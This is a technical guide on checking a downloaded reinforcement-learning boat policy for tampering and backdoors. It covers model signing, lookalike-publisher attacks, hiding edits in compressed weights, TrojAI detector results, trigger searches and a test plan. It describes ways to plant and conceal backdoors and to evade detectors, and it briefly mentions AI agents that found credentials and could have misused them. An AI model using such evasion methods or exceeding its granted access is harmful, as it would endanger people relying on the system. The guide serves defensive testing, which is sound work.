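If somebody alters one weight in the boat policy, the file's hash will no longer match the manifest. If the attacker also changes the manifest to match, the manifest's signature will no longer be valid. To get past both checks, the attacker needs the maker's private key or has to persuade the agency to accept a different public key.

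The format accepts keys from an organisation's own certificate system, self-signed certificates and bare key pairs. All of these leave the maker with a secret to guard for years and to replace if it leaks. Google (2025) doubts that the average developer wants this work, and recommends Sigstore, a free set of signing tools that ties each signature to an online identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process:

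1. The maker, or the maker's automated training job, logs in through an identity provider such as a company's sign-in service.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for that identity, which is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the model's manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The maker publishes the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

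The recipient can check all of this long after the certificate has expired. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how the format puts the manifest, signature and this supporting material into one file beside the model.

Entries in the log are permanent, and anyone can read them. If somebody takes over the maker's login and signs an altered policy, the log will contain an entry that the maker didn't create. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* therefore advises signers to watch the log for unexpected use of their identity. The log doesn't notify signers itself, and a small research group may never check it.

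A signature is most useful when an attacker has stolen access to the maker's hub account, as OpenAI's agents could have done with the credentials they found in July 2026. With that access, the attacker can replace the model and any hash shown on the page, but can't sign as the maker without the maker's signing key or login.

IBM publishes an example command for checking its Granite language models. The command specifies an email address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and IBM's own sign-in service. Specifying the service matters because another identity provider might confirm the same address on weaker evidence. The command also ignores version-control files. The check does not cover anything on such an ignore list, so the agency should keep the list short and make sure that no program loads anything on it.

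### An altered boat policy under a similar name

Suppose a research group called Tidemark Lab trained the boat policy and published it under the account tidemark-lab. An attacker downloads it, edits a few weights with a method like InfrectroRL, and uploads the result under the account tidemarklab. The new page has the same description and test scores. The attacker also signs the file with a newly created email account.

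| Check | What a careful check shows | How a careless check passes the altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The account name differs by a hyphen from the one on the group's website | The name looks right and the download count is high |
| Version | The page's history begins after the group's own release | The agency pins the attacker's version, which then stays fixed and altered |
| Hash | The hash differs from the one in the group's paper | The agency compares the file with a hash on the attacker's page |
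| Signature | The signer is not the group | The agency accepts any valid signature, or copies the expected address from the attacker's page |
| Training record | The record's hash for the finished policy doesn't match the file | The agency reads the copied description and compares nothing |
| Approved copy | The file never reaches the approved store | The agency signs the altered file itself |
| Loading | The boat's computer rejects the file, because the agency never signed it | The boat's computer confirms every morning that nobody has changed the altered file |

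Hash and signature checks can pass on a tampered model if the agency gets the expected hash or signer from the same page as the file, because an attacker who controls that page can change both. An agency can avoid this by having one employee write down the expected account, hash and signer before another downloads anything.

If a model's developers haven't published a hash or signature separately from the download, the agency has less to compare the file against. It can still ask the developers for the release's hash, using an address from their university website. Providing the hash should take them about a minute if someone there still works on the project.

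An attacker who controls the storage can also delete a signature or swap in an older signed file. Kliukovkin's design for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on server clusters, addresses both attacks. It blocks start-up if the signature is missing or wrong. Its policy for accepting signatures also specifies the model's name and, if possible, its version, because otherwise any file the maker had ever signed would pass. If Tidemark Lab's first release had trouble detecting small boats and its second fixed this, an attacker could reinstall the first without forging anything. The agency can prevent that by requiring the exact hash of the release it approved. KServe's developers are still reviewing the proposal.

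### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature establishes provenance and not intent, as Kliukovkin puts it, so a backdoored policy can carry a valid one.

The signature also doesn't show what happened to the file before it was signed. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in NGC, its own catalogue. Anyone who can alter the weights after training but before signing gets the company's valid signature on the altered version. Sigstore recommends signing automatically inside the training job, which leaves much less time for tampering. Even that wouldn't stop an insider who changes the reward before training starts. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a case in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged the company's internal models.

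The agency can hold a signer responsible only if it can find the person or organisation behind the signing identity. If two files are signed from an anonymous email account, the signatures show only that the same account signed both.

### Build attestations and bills of materials

The agency can also learn more from build attestations and bills of materials. A build attestation is a signed statement of the inputs, commands and machine used to produce a file, along with the file's hash. A bill of materials lists what went into the file. In a GitHub discussion, ralphbean explains that model signatures, build attestations and bills of materials can all use the same underlying format, in-toto, in which each party in a supply chain records the steps it performed.

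A useful attestation for the boat policy would include the hash of the starting weights (or a note that they were random), the simulator version, the reward code, the training settings and the hash of the finished policy. If somebody edited the weights afterwards, the hash of the edited policy would not match the one in the attestation.

The bill of materials would list the training library and its version, along with any opponents the policy practiced against. If someone later discovers that a library was corrupted, the agency can look up which of its policies were trained with it, though the list may not reveal the corruption when the agency downloads a policy.

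General bill-of-materials formats for AI may need additions for reinforcement learning. They typically have fields for datasets, but a policy trained in a simulator generates its own experience, so the simulator and the reward code matter more than any dataset. A hash of the reward code is of little use unless the agency can also read the code.

If Tidemark Lab's own computer produces the attestation, a dishonest member of the group can put anything in it. Falsifying it is harder if a separate build service runs the training and signs the attestation itself. Gan and Ghodsi describe a stricter system, Atlas, which runs its recording software in a protected area of the processor to guard against tampering. They contrast this with the descriptions on Hugging Face, which may include build details and file hashes but give the reader no certain way to verify them. Even with the strictest system,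 the attestation could be accurate and the reward code could still contain a backdoor.

These records are also still loosely connected. Maruseac and colleagues say the OpenSSF format might in future include training data sources, model version and hardware. Ralphbean asks whether the model's signature should also cover the hashes of its other records. If it doesn't, somebody could remove an unfavorable attestation from the download without invalidating the signature.

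### Models that somebody compresses after signing

Many people who download a language model run a smaller version of it, often made by a third party, instead of the file its maker signed. In the smaller version, each weight is stored in fewer bits. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied whether an outsider could verify that such a file came from the signed original.

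The most direct method is to repeat the compression and compare the results bit for bit. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face pages for GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and found 198 that contained usable model files. None recorded everything needed for an exact repeat. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. Every page lacked a description of the computing environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and the format has no field for one.

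They then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four pages with unusually good documentation. Using only the information on the page, they recreated one. With two more details, they recreated seven on a PC-type processor and five on an ARM processor. Those details were the number of bits used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls how the processor rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A tiny rounding difference can change the scale the program uses for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

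An attacker can hide changes among legitimate differences of this kind. In a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights, a verifier who didn't know the original environment would have to tolerate up to about two million small, evenly scattered changes. Targeted changes can be even harder to notice. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers for a single word, and none of their three statistical tests detected the edit. A similar edit failed on one of the three prompts they tried.

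The third party's signature on the compressed file doesn't help much, because it identifies who compressed the model, but a dishonest third party can sign a sabotaged version just as easily. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of all the inputs, so that others can repeat the work and publish whether they got the same file. With the rounding option switched off, the files matched across both kinds of processor in their main test, and the measured loss of quality was negligible. As of September 2026, the compression program did not switch this option off by default.

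Repeating only part of the compression is a poor substitute. If a file has $N$ blocks of weights, an attacker has altered $m$ of them, and the verifier recomputes $k$ blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

If ten of a file's million blocks have been altered, checking 10,000 blocks at random gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them. A 95% chance requires checking about 259,000 blocks, more than a quarter of the file.

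Liu and Tsai's survey also covered some speech, image and video models, but its experiments used only language models. A policy as small as the boat's hardly needs compressing, but one that processes camera images on a small on-board computer might. In that case, the agency should download the full weights, verify them and compress them itself. But if the maker prepared the original weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after compression, repeating the compression exactly would reproduce that behaviour without revealing it. The agency should therefore run its behavioural tests on the compressed version, which is the one the boat will use.

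### Verifying again when the model loads

A model file that was genuine when first checked may not stay that way, because a technician could install the wrong version or an intruder could alter the approved copy. Checking the file every time the system starts takes time, and for very large models, how much time depends on how the system does the check.

Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds to the delivery of files of up to 140 gigabytes. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1%. Computing it afterwards added 7% for a 14-gigabyte file and 53% for a 140-gigabyte file, because the larger file no longer fitted in the computer's memory and had to be read back from disk.

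Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry for models that load directly into graphics processor (GPU) memory, which ordinary signing tools can't inspect. Sentry splits the weights into blocks, hashes many blocks at once on the GPU, and combines the results into one hash. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, hashing on the main processor took up to 26 seconds. Sentry's fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast, depending on the model and the type of hash.

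The largest speed-up is for SHA3, a type of hash that ordinary processors compute slowly. For the more common SHA256, the gain on the same GPU was at most about 30 times. Signing took about 9 milliseconds, and the extra memory used was 54 megabytes for an 8,623-megabyte model. Sentry also checks training data as it loads, which took 13% of the data-processing time with small batches of images, compared with 41% for a conventional method.

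Sentry runs only on NVIDIA hardware. Its checks are reliable only if the signer and the verifying computer are secure, and it can't detect changes made after the weights reach the GPU. Its block-by-block hash differs from an ordinary file hash, so an agency using it would probably have to verify the maker's signature once in the usual way and then sign its approved copy with Sentry.

The harbour boat doesn't need any of this, because its computer can run a full check every time it starts the policy. Even at the slowest rate that Gan and Ghodsi give for the main processor, about 330 megabytes a second, hashing a one-megabyte policy takes about 3 milliseconds.

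It is harder to make sure that the model that runs is the one that was checked. Kliukovkin describes how another program on the same machine could change the file after it is checked but before it is used. In KServe, the check also doesn't run again if only the main program restarts. A simple remedy for a small policy is for the program to read the file into memory once, hash those bytes, and build the network from the same bytes.

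Larger systems can use ready-made tools. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces one that validates models on server clusters. Kliukovkin points out that the tool works only where operators have set it up and that it can't require a model to match an exact hash.

The agency also has to decide what happens when the check fails. A system that only logs a warning still runs the altered policy, so Kliukovkin recommends warnings only as a temporary stage. If the system blocks the policy instead, anyone who can damage the file can stop the boat from starting. The boat therefore needs a conventional autopilot or a crew member ready to take over in case the computer restarts in the shipping channel and the check fails.

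### How common signing is

Some large publishers have started signing their models, but the practice is far from routine. NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OpenSSF specification, reports that NGC and Google's hub Kaggle are adopting it. When version 1.0 of the signing library launched in 2025, Sigstore described a future goal of having hubs run the checks themselves and show the results on each model's page. Kliukovkin found in 2026 that recipients still mostly have to verify downloads by hand.

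No one appears to have published a count of how many models on any large hub are signed. There is even less evidence about reinforcement learning checkpoints, and no public source shows that their makers routinely sign them. The OpenSSF format works with any type of file, so they could be signed, but many of the policies on hubs are practice exercises by individuals, who have little reason to sign them. The harbour agency will probably find that its boat policy is unsigned.

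### What to do without a signature

**Comparing the weights with a known original** is the best option if the agency can find one. Suppose the boat policy has 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and two outputs, for a total of 5,634 parameters. An attacker who takes over one neuron in each hidden layer changes at most about 150 of them, or less than 3%. A script would quickly find the changes, and their concentration around two neurons would be hard to explain without tampering.

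The comparison is much harder if the file is supposed to differ from the original. Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little, so an attacker could edit the policy, fine-tune it briefly, and describe the result as an improved version. An attacker could also reorder the neurons within a layer, along with their connections. The policy would behave as before, but a simple comparison would show many differences.

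More sophisticated methods look for similarities that suggest two models are related. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* applies two of them to language models from NVIDIA and Alibaba, some of which share an ancestor. One method compares patterns in the weights and the other compares behaviour. These methods might confirm that the boat policy descends from Tidemark Lab's, but a sabotaged copy would descend from it too. And if the original has a backdoor, an exact copy will also have it.

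**Asking for training records** takes little effort. The agency can request the code, settings, random seeds, intermediate checkpoints and reward curves. A contract can require a supplier to provide them, but an anonymous uploader may not reply. A dishonest maker can invent records or leave out the altered episodes, and even accurate records can look normal when the training was not. For example, the training curves gave little sign of trouble when Liu and colleagues used hostile practice opponents. Intermediate checkpoints are harder to fake than a curve, and the agency can use them for a stronger check.

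**Rerunning part of the training** means starting from an intermediate checkpoint, repeating the maker's steps, and checking whether the result matches the maker's next checkpoint. Software developers routinely do this kind of check on ordinary programs. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which independent rebuilds exactly reproduced more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

Training is much less predictable than building a program. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. In reinforcement learning, a tiny difference can make the policy choose another action, and from then on the agent collects different experience. Liu and Tsai didn't study training, but when they repeated a simpler calculation, recomputing a model's calibration data from the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. Using the new values changed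 141 of the compressed model's 335 blocks of numbers.

Compression on the same machine with the same program gave identical files every time. The agency should therefore ask for the maker's exact hardware and software versions. A bit-for-bit match would be strong evidence that the stated code was used for that part of the training, though a mismatch would prove very little.

A partial rerun can also miss the tampering. If the maker saved 300 checkpoints and tampered with ten of the stretches of training between them, rerunning 30 stretches chosen at random would include at least one tampered stretch about 66% of the time. The agency should always include the final stretch, where an edit to the finished weights would show up.

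With the simple simulator from the earlier cost example, rerunning 30 stretches of a million steps each would take about four hours. Rerunning the whole training would take 42 hours and cost about $125 in computing. At that price, the agency may as well rerun everything and use the resulting policy, without worrying about whether it exactly matches the maker's. The agency would still have to read the maker's code first, because rerunning code that plants a backdoor would produce another backdoored policy.

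If none of these checks is possible, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise keeping a visible record of what could not be verified. For the boat policy, the agency's risk register entry could state that the file has no signature, list the checks that staff tried and their results, and name the official who accepted the risk. It should also specify what would allow the agency to close the entry, such as a hash confirmed by Tidemark Lab or a replacement that the agency trains itself. Without this entry, a later manager who sees good test results could easily assume that someone had also checked where the policy came from.

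## Testing a policy for hidden behaviour

The harbour agency may know exactly who made its boat policy and still know little about how the policy behaves. It can run the policy many times in a simulator and watch for odd behaviour. These tests will usually expose a poor policy, but they will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Why ordinary test runs miss a rare trigger

A test run can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears in it, and the tester usually doesn't know what the trigger is.

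In TrojAI's coloured corridor, the trigger was a pattern on nine wall squares, each in one of six colours. There are 6⁹ = 10,077,696 such patterns. If a tester runs $n$ episodes with random colours, the chance of showing the right pattern at least once is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}077{,}696}\right)^n$$

For 10,000 episodes, this is about 0.1%. A 95% chance takes about 30 million episodes.

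The calculation assumes that each square is equally likely to be any of the six colours, independently of the others, and that the agent sees all nine squares in every episode. It also assumes that the exact pattern always triggers the backdoor, that nothing else does, and that the tester recognises the result.

Mistakes caused by the trigger may be hard to tell from ordinary ones. If the policy picks the wrong object once in 10,000 episodes for ordinary reasons, a tester who runs 30 million episodes would see about 3,000 ordinary mistakes and only about three caused by the trigger.

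Computing is a smaller obstacle if the simulator is fast. Running 30 million voyages of 1,000 steps each on the harbour agency's simple simulator would take about 175 days on one machine, or nine days on 20 machines, and cost about $12,600. The detailed simulator would need 19 years of machine time and about $500,000.

The odds improve greatly if the backdoor also responds to patterns that resemble the trigger:

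| Squares that may differ from the trigger | Patterns that set off the backdoor | Chance of showing one in 10,000 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% | 30 million |
| Up to 1 | 46 | 4.5% | 656,000 |
| Up to 2 | 946 | 61% | 32,000 |
| Up to 3 | 11,446 | over 99.9% | 2,600 |

The Johns Hopkins and NIST team's extra training on near-matches in effect moved its corridor agents up this table.

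An attacker who targets the boat has less freedom to do this. A trigger made of two launches in a swell has to tolerate some variation, so it is easier for a tester to find.

### How TrojAI scored its detectors

TrojAI ran its research as a series of contests called rounds. Teams wrote detectors, which are programs that examine a model and return the probability that it has a backdoor. The teams practised on labelled models, and NIST then ran the detectors on a test set kept on its own computers. NIST also held back another set to check whether the detectors had become too specialised.

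Reese and colleagues report two main scores. One is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Cross-entropy measures how accurate the detector's probabilities are. For each model, it is $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. The score is the average over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, while one wrong answer given with 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the total before averaging. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, and the programme later made AUC its main score.

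AUC measures how well a detector ranks a collection of models. An agency with one downloaded policy has no other models to rank it against, so it also needs a probability or pass mark it can trust. Cross-entropy is a better guide than AUC to whether the detector provides one.

### Weight analysis

Training a backdoor into a policy changes its weights. No single weight need look wrong, but the changes may leave a statistical pattern. Weight analysis looks for this pattern without running the policy:

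1. Collect many similar models, some clean and some backdoored, and label them.
2. Reduce each model to a list of summary numbers. For each layer, these might be the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups using these numbers.
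4. Calculate the same numbers for the unknown model and give them to the classifier.

A team from ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley, used this approach. Another method uses individual weights instead of the summaries. It selects the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them, and fits a simple linear classifier to those weights.

Individual weights are a less stable clue because an attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the policy's behaviour. Sorting the weights by size solves this problem but discards their positions. On image classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 in one test and lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 in another.

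The table shows how these methods and two others performed in the first two reinforcement learning rounds. The linear classifier's developers had 238 labelled models for the lava room and 222 for the scattered lava.

| Method | Lava room: AUC | Lava room: cross-entropy | Scattered lava: AUC | Scattered lava: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary numbers (ICSI) | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
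| Linear classifier, seven versions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.65–0.79 |
| Histograms of weights (SRI International) | 0.98 | 0.20 | not reported | not reported |
| Sensitivity to inputs (SRI International) | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Weight analysis was fast. ICSI's program checked all the models in about 10 minutes in the first round and 17 in the second. But the linear classifier did much worse in the scattered-lava environment. It still ranked most backdoored models above clean ones, but its probabilities were about as useful as answering 50% for every model.

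The type of trigger may explain part of the difference. In the lava room, the trigger pushed the observation's numbers far outside their normal range, whereas in the scattered lava it was an arrangement of ordinary squares. If a policy needs less unusual weights to recognise an ordinary arrangement, weight analysis will also be less likely to detect a policy triggered by two launches beside a survey boat.

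The boat policy's small size is an advantage because a backdoor in a large model can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation. However, Reese and colleagues warn that a network much larger than its task requires has spare capacity that can hide a backdoor, and even a small network can be too large for an easy task.

TrojAI's backdoored policies were all backdoored during training, so these scores don't show how well weight analysis detects backdoors added by editing weights. InfrectroRL, the editing attack by Vyas and colleagues, may need some unusually large weights to strengthen the trigger's signal. Checking the largest weights in each layer could find them, but an attacker who knew about that check could probably spread the increase over more neurons.

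### Measuring sensitivity to inputs

The best scores in the table came from a method that examines how a policy responds to ordinary observations. Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as monitoring how a policy evaluates what it observes when it chooses an action. The detector calculates

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}$$

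where $x_j$ is one number in the observation and $z_i$ is one of the network's outputs. The outputs include a score for each action and an estimate of the future reward. $J_{ij}$ is how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. The lava agent has 147 inputs, three actions and one reward estimate, so each observation gives 588 such numbers. A classifier trained on known clean and backdoored policies then looks for suspicious patterns in them.

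In a clean agent, seeing lava ahead lowers the score for moving forward. In the backdoored example that Reese and colleagues show, lava does not have this effect, even though the trigger is absent. The detector can therefore find signs of a backdoor without knowing or guessing the trigger.

A detector developed for the lava room also worked in the scattered lava task without any adjustment, with an AUC of 0.98. This is encouraging, but the two tasks have the same kind of grid and the same harmful outcome, and neither resembles a harbour. The method also needs the reward estimate, which a download may leave out because the policy can choose actions without it.

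### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the usual steps are:

1. Choose a wrong answer that an attacker might want, and collect some ordinary images.
2. Add a candidate trigger to the images, such as a small patch of random colours.
3. Calculate how each number in the patch affects the model's output, and change the patch to make the wrong answer more likely. Repeat this many times while keeping the patch small.
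4. Try the result on new images. If a small patch reliably produces the wrong answer, the model may have a backdoor.
5. Repeat the search for other wrong answers and starting points.

If trigger inversion succeeds, the tester has an input that demonstrates the problem, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that the problem exists. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, especially for larger models.

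Testing can also be very slow. For models that locate objects in images, existing programs took an average of 50 hours per model, while the contest allowed 10 minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by testing only the most promising combinations of object, location and wrong answer.

An attacker can also make the trigger harder to find. Researchers at Indiana University developed GRASP, which changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger. It defeated searches that improve a candidate trigger step by step.

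TrojAI's results provide little evidence about how well trigger inversion works on policies. Reese and colleagues list SRI's perfect AUCs from the two lava rounds among the trigger inversion results, but these appear to come from the sensitivity method, which does not reconstruct a trigger. The steps above are also harder to apply to a policy because the trigger may be a sequence of events, the damage may come many time steps later, and most simulators can't calculate how a small change to the trigger would affect the final outcome.

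### Using a hostile opponent to search for triggers

A tester can avoid that calculation by training another agent to find the trigger through trial and error. Guo, Li and colleagues did this in *PolicyCleanse* for two-player games in which certain moves by one player make the other collapse. The tester needs to run the suspect policy and see its rewards, but does not need its weights.

The search has two phases. In the first, the searching agent makes moves for $N$ steps and earns the negative of the suspect policy's reward, so it learns to do whatever hurts the other player. In the second, it stands still for $M$ steps while the tester calculates

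$$R_{sum} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M-1} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the suspect policy's reward at step $t$. If $R_{sum}$ is unusually high, or a simulated humanoid falls over, the search counts the moves as a trigger and gives the searching agent a bonus. The waiting phase is necessary because a triggered policy may take a while to fail. The researchers set $M$ to 50, and $N$ to 40 for four-legged "ants" and 10 for humanoids.

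For each type of agent and game, the search used many random starting conditions and correctly classified all 50 backdoored and all 50 clean agents. In several games, the moves it found looked much like the attacker's and had a similar effect on the backdoored agents.

A single search was much less reliable. The success rate over 500 random starting conditions was at least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. The lowest rates probably come from backdoors that make the agent freeze or act randomly, which cause fewer defeats. At 11.6% per search, a tester would need 25 independent searches for a 95% chance of success. In another experiment, one starting condition was enough to identify about 80% of backdoored agents in three of the four games, and three were enough for all of them.

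*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) aims to find triggers with fewer simulated runs by using Monte-Carlo planning, which tests sequences of moves in the simulator and concentrates on the promising ones. Needing fewer runs could matter a great deal with the agency's detailed simulator. The result depends on where each run starts, so the tester still has to try several starting situations.

Both methods look for a drop in the suspect policy's reward, but a trigger can also raise the reward, as in the *PNAct* experiments. The searching agent should therefore look for near-collisions, groundings and other harm that the agency can measure itself.

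This kind of search will also find ordinary weaknesses, since any policy may handle some situations badly. A failure it finds is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, but a policy that steers a boat towards other vessels is unsafe whatever the cause.

### Detectors that watch the policy run

Two methods from 2026 look for backdoors while the policy is running. Yu and colleagues observed that several kinds of attack change how often a policy chooses each action. In single-agent tasks, clean policies vary little in these frequencies, so a change is easier to spot.

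*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a detector that uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The detector learns the agent's normal behaviour and marks individual time steps where the uncertainty is high. It does not need the policy's weights or a complete episode.

These detectors could help the agency sort through thousands of test runs, because they can flag a strange manoeuvre that did not end in an accident. But they can catch a triggered action only if the trigger appears, so the tester still has to find or stage the trigger.

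### What the TrojAI detectors missed

The detectors also did well in later reinforcement learning rounds. Reese and colleagues report these averages:

| Round | Models | Detectors included | Average AUC | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered lava, August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Coloured corridor, September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Three-wheeled car, October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.294 |

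These averages overstate how well the detectors performed overall because they leave out weak ones. They include only detectors that had a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85, and that could analyse more than half the models.

Even these detectors were less accurate on some policies. Only five of the 17 correctly classified a corridor policy with one trigger pattern, while nine or ten did for three other patterns. The detectors were right about 95% of the time for corridor policies with lower normal rewards, but only 85% for those with higher ones. They were also less accurate when the trigger worked every time.

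The car round had a similar result. The detectors were right about 94% of the time for less successful policies and 84% for more successful ones. Deep, narrow networks were harder to classify, and the position of the second block also mattered. There were too few models to measure the differences precisely, but they suggest that better-made backdoors are harder to detect. In the scattered lava, Reese and colleagues could not reliably identify what made a policy hard to classify.

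Some detectors were also overfitted to the models their developers had practised on. The evaluators studied this in three image classification rounds. In one round, three successive entries from the same team did very well on the practice models and poorly on the hidden ones. Some detectors that did well in their own round did badly in the others, although later entries from one team worked across more rounds. The evaluators did not repeat this study for the reinforcement learning rounds, but the harbour agency should expect a detector built for grid worlds to do worse on its boat.

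### What an agency lacks

The contests gave teams example models labelled as clean or backdoored, built for the same task as the test models and often with the same network designs. The harbour agency has one policy, and nobody has published a set of clean and backdoored survey-boat policies to compare it with. TrojAI made its contests more realistic over time by giving teams fewer examples, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored model.

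The agency could make its own reference set. With the simple simulator, each training run costs about $125 in computing, so a set of 222 policies would cost about $28,000. With the detailed simulator, the same set would cost about $1.1 million. A smaller set may be enough, since the linear classifier reached an AUC above 0.95 with 20 practice models in one image task, but nobody knows whether this would hold for boats. The agency would also have to guess what kinds of backdoor to include.

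An agency that has trained even one good clean policy can use it on the boat and discard the download, so reference sets make more sense for a central testing body that can reuse them for many agencies. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated testing team or certification body, but for security testing in general.

If the downloaded model is a fine-tuned version of a trusted original, comparing the two helps testers find hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect when they could examine the difference between a model and its clean source.

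### What a positive result means

Suppose one downloadable policy in a thousand has a backdoor. This rate is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one. Suppose also that a detector flags 95% of backdoored policies and 5% of clean ones. This is roughly what an AUC of 0.99 allows if the detector's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

Among 100,000 policies, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean policies. The chance that a flagged policy is backdoored is therefore

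$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

About 98% of the detector's alarms are false, compared with 5% in a contest where half the models are backdoored.

An alarm still raises the probability of a backdoor about 19-fold, which is a good reason to investigate. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the policy, the probability rises to about 27%, provided the two detectors' errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent if both detectors analyse weights, so a trigger search would be a better second test. If further testing finds nothing, the agency can still reject the policy without accusing its maker of wrongdoing.

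A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000, though this figure also depends on the assumed rates. An attacker who can run the same detector before publishing a policy can keep training new versions until one passes, so the detector's 95% success rate means very little for that attacker's policies.

### A test plan for the harbour boat

The agency is more likely to find hidden behaviour if it stages events that an outsider could arrange but that rarely happen in ordinary traffic. It should test the exact version of the policy that it will install, in a simulator that the policy's maker did not supply. It should also keep its test situations private, so that nobody can train a policy to pass them.

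Before the first run, the agency writes down what counts as a failure, such as passing too close to another vessel, entering shallow water, or making a hard turn for no visible reason. It then runs 10,000 ordinary voyages with the policy and repeats them with the conventional autopilot. An engineer looks at the recording of each voyage where only the policy fails.

**Staging formations.** Each of two launches could be placed in any of 60 positions, set by 12 directions and five distances from the boat. That gives 1,770 pairs of different positions. Testing each pair in five situations, such as a straight survey line, a turn and a strong cross-current, takes 8,850 runs. If each run covers five minutes of simulated time, the runs would take about 44 minutes in total on the simple simulator and about 30 hours on the detailed one.

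A narrow trigger could fall between these positions, so the agency should run ten versions of each test with small random changes in distance, direction and speed. This takes about seven hours on the simple simulator and 12 days on the detailed one.

The tests should also vary other things outsiders can control, such as a vessel that stops suddenly for a few seconds, a repeated series of turns, a newly placed buoy or a row of moored barges. Some tests should use radio positions that disagree with the radar, since a false broadcast may be easier to arrange than a second launch. Others should set groups of readings to their highest or lowest values, the kind of trigger InfrectroRL uses.

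**Searching for worse cases.** Next, the agency trains a hostile agent to steer the launches, rewarding it for near-collisions and groundings. The launches must obey realistic limits on speed and turning, or the search may find manoeuvres that no real vessel could perform. Twenty-five searches of 30 million steps each would take about 104 hours on the simple simulator and cost about $300. The same searches would cost about $12,500 on the detailed simulator, so a planning method that needs fewer runs would be worth trying there.

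When a test fails, the engineer repeats it with one launch removed, then with the formation slightly wider or narrower. A policy that handles each launch well on its own but turns towards a particular pair of launches is much more suspicious than one that handles all close traffic badly. Running the autopilot in the same situation shows whether a safe manoeuvre was available.

**Testing on the water.** Finally, two real launches hold some of the formations while the conventional autopilot steers the boat. The policy receives live sensor readings, but its commands go only to a log. If it outputs a command for a hard turn towards one of the launches, the engineer can see it without putting anyone at risk.

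This arrangement would miss harm that builds up over several of the policy's own actions, because the boat never carries them out. To look for such harm, the agency can let the policy steer in deep, empty water, with the launches well away and a crew member ready to take the controls.

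## Removing a backdoor and limiting the damage in use

If the tests show that the boat's policy turns towards any pair of launches that flank it, the agency can discard the policy or try to remove the backdoor. Discarding it is usually better, because no known method is certain to remove a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods that TrojAI tried can reduce the threat, but some weakness may remain.

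### When cleaning is worth trying

With the simple simulator, training a new policy takes about 42 hours and $125 of computing, so cleaning the old one saves little. With the detailed simulator, training a new policy takes 69 days and costs about $5,000, while a cleaning run of 30 million steps takes a week and costs $500. Cleaning might then be worth trying as a stopgap while the replacement trains, provided the agency has found the trigger and can check whether the cleaned policy still responds to it. Cleaning is easier to justify for a large base model that the agency could never train itself.

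If the backdoor looks deliberate, the agency should discard the policy even when that is expensive. A maker who hid one trigger may have hidden another, and the two best-known cleaning methods, BIRD and SHINE, both assume there is only one.

A detector alarm is different because most such alarms are probably false and there may be no known trigger to remove. The agency can replace the policy if that takes little money or effort, or keep it and rely on the protections described below. In every case, it should keep a copy of the suspect file as evidence.

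### Fine-tuning

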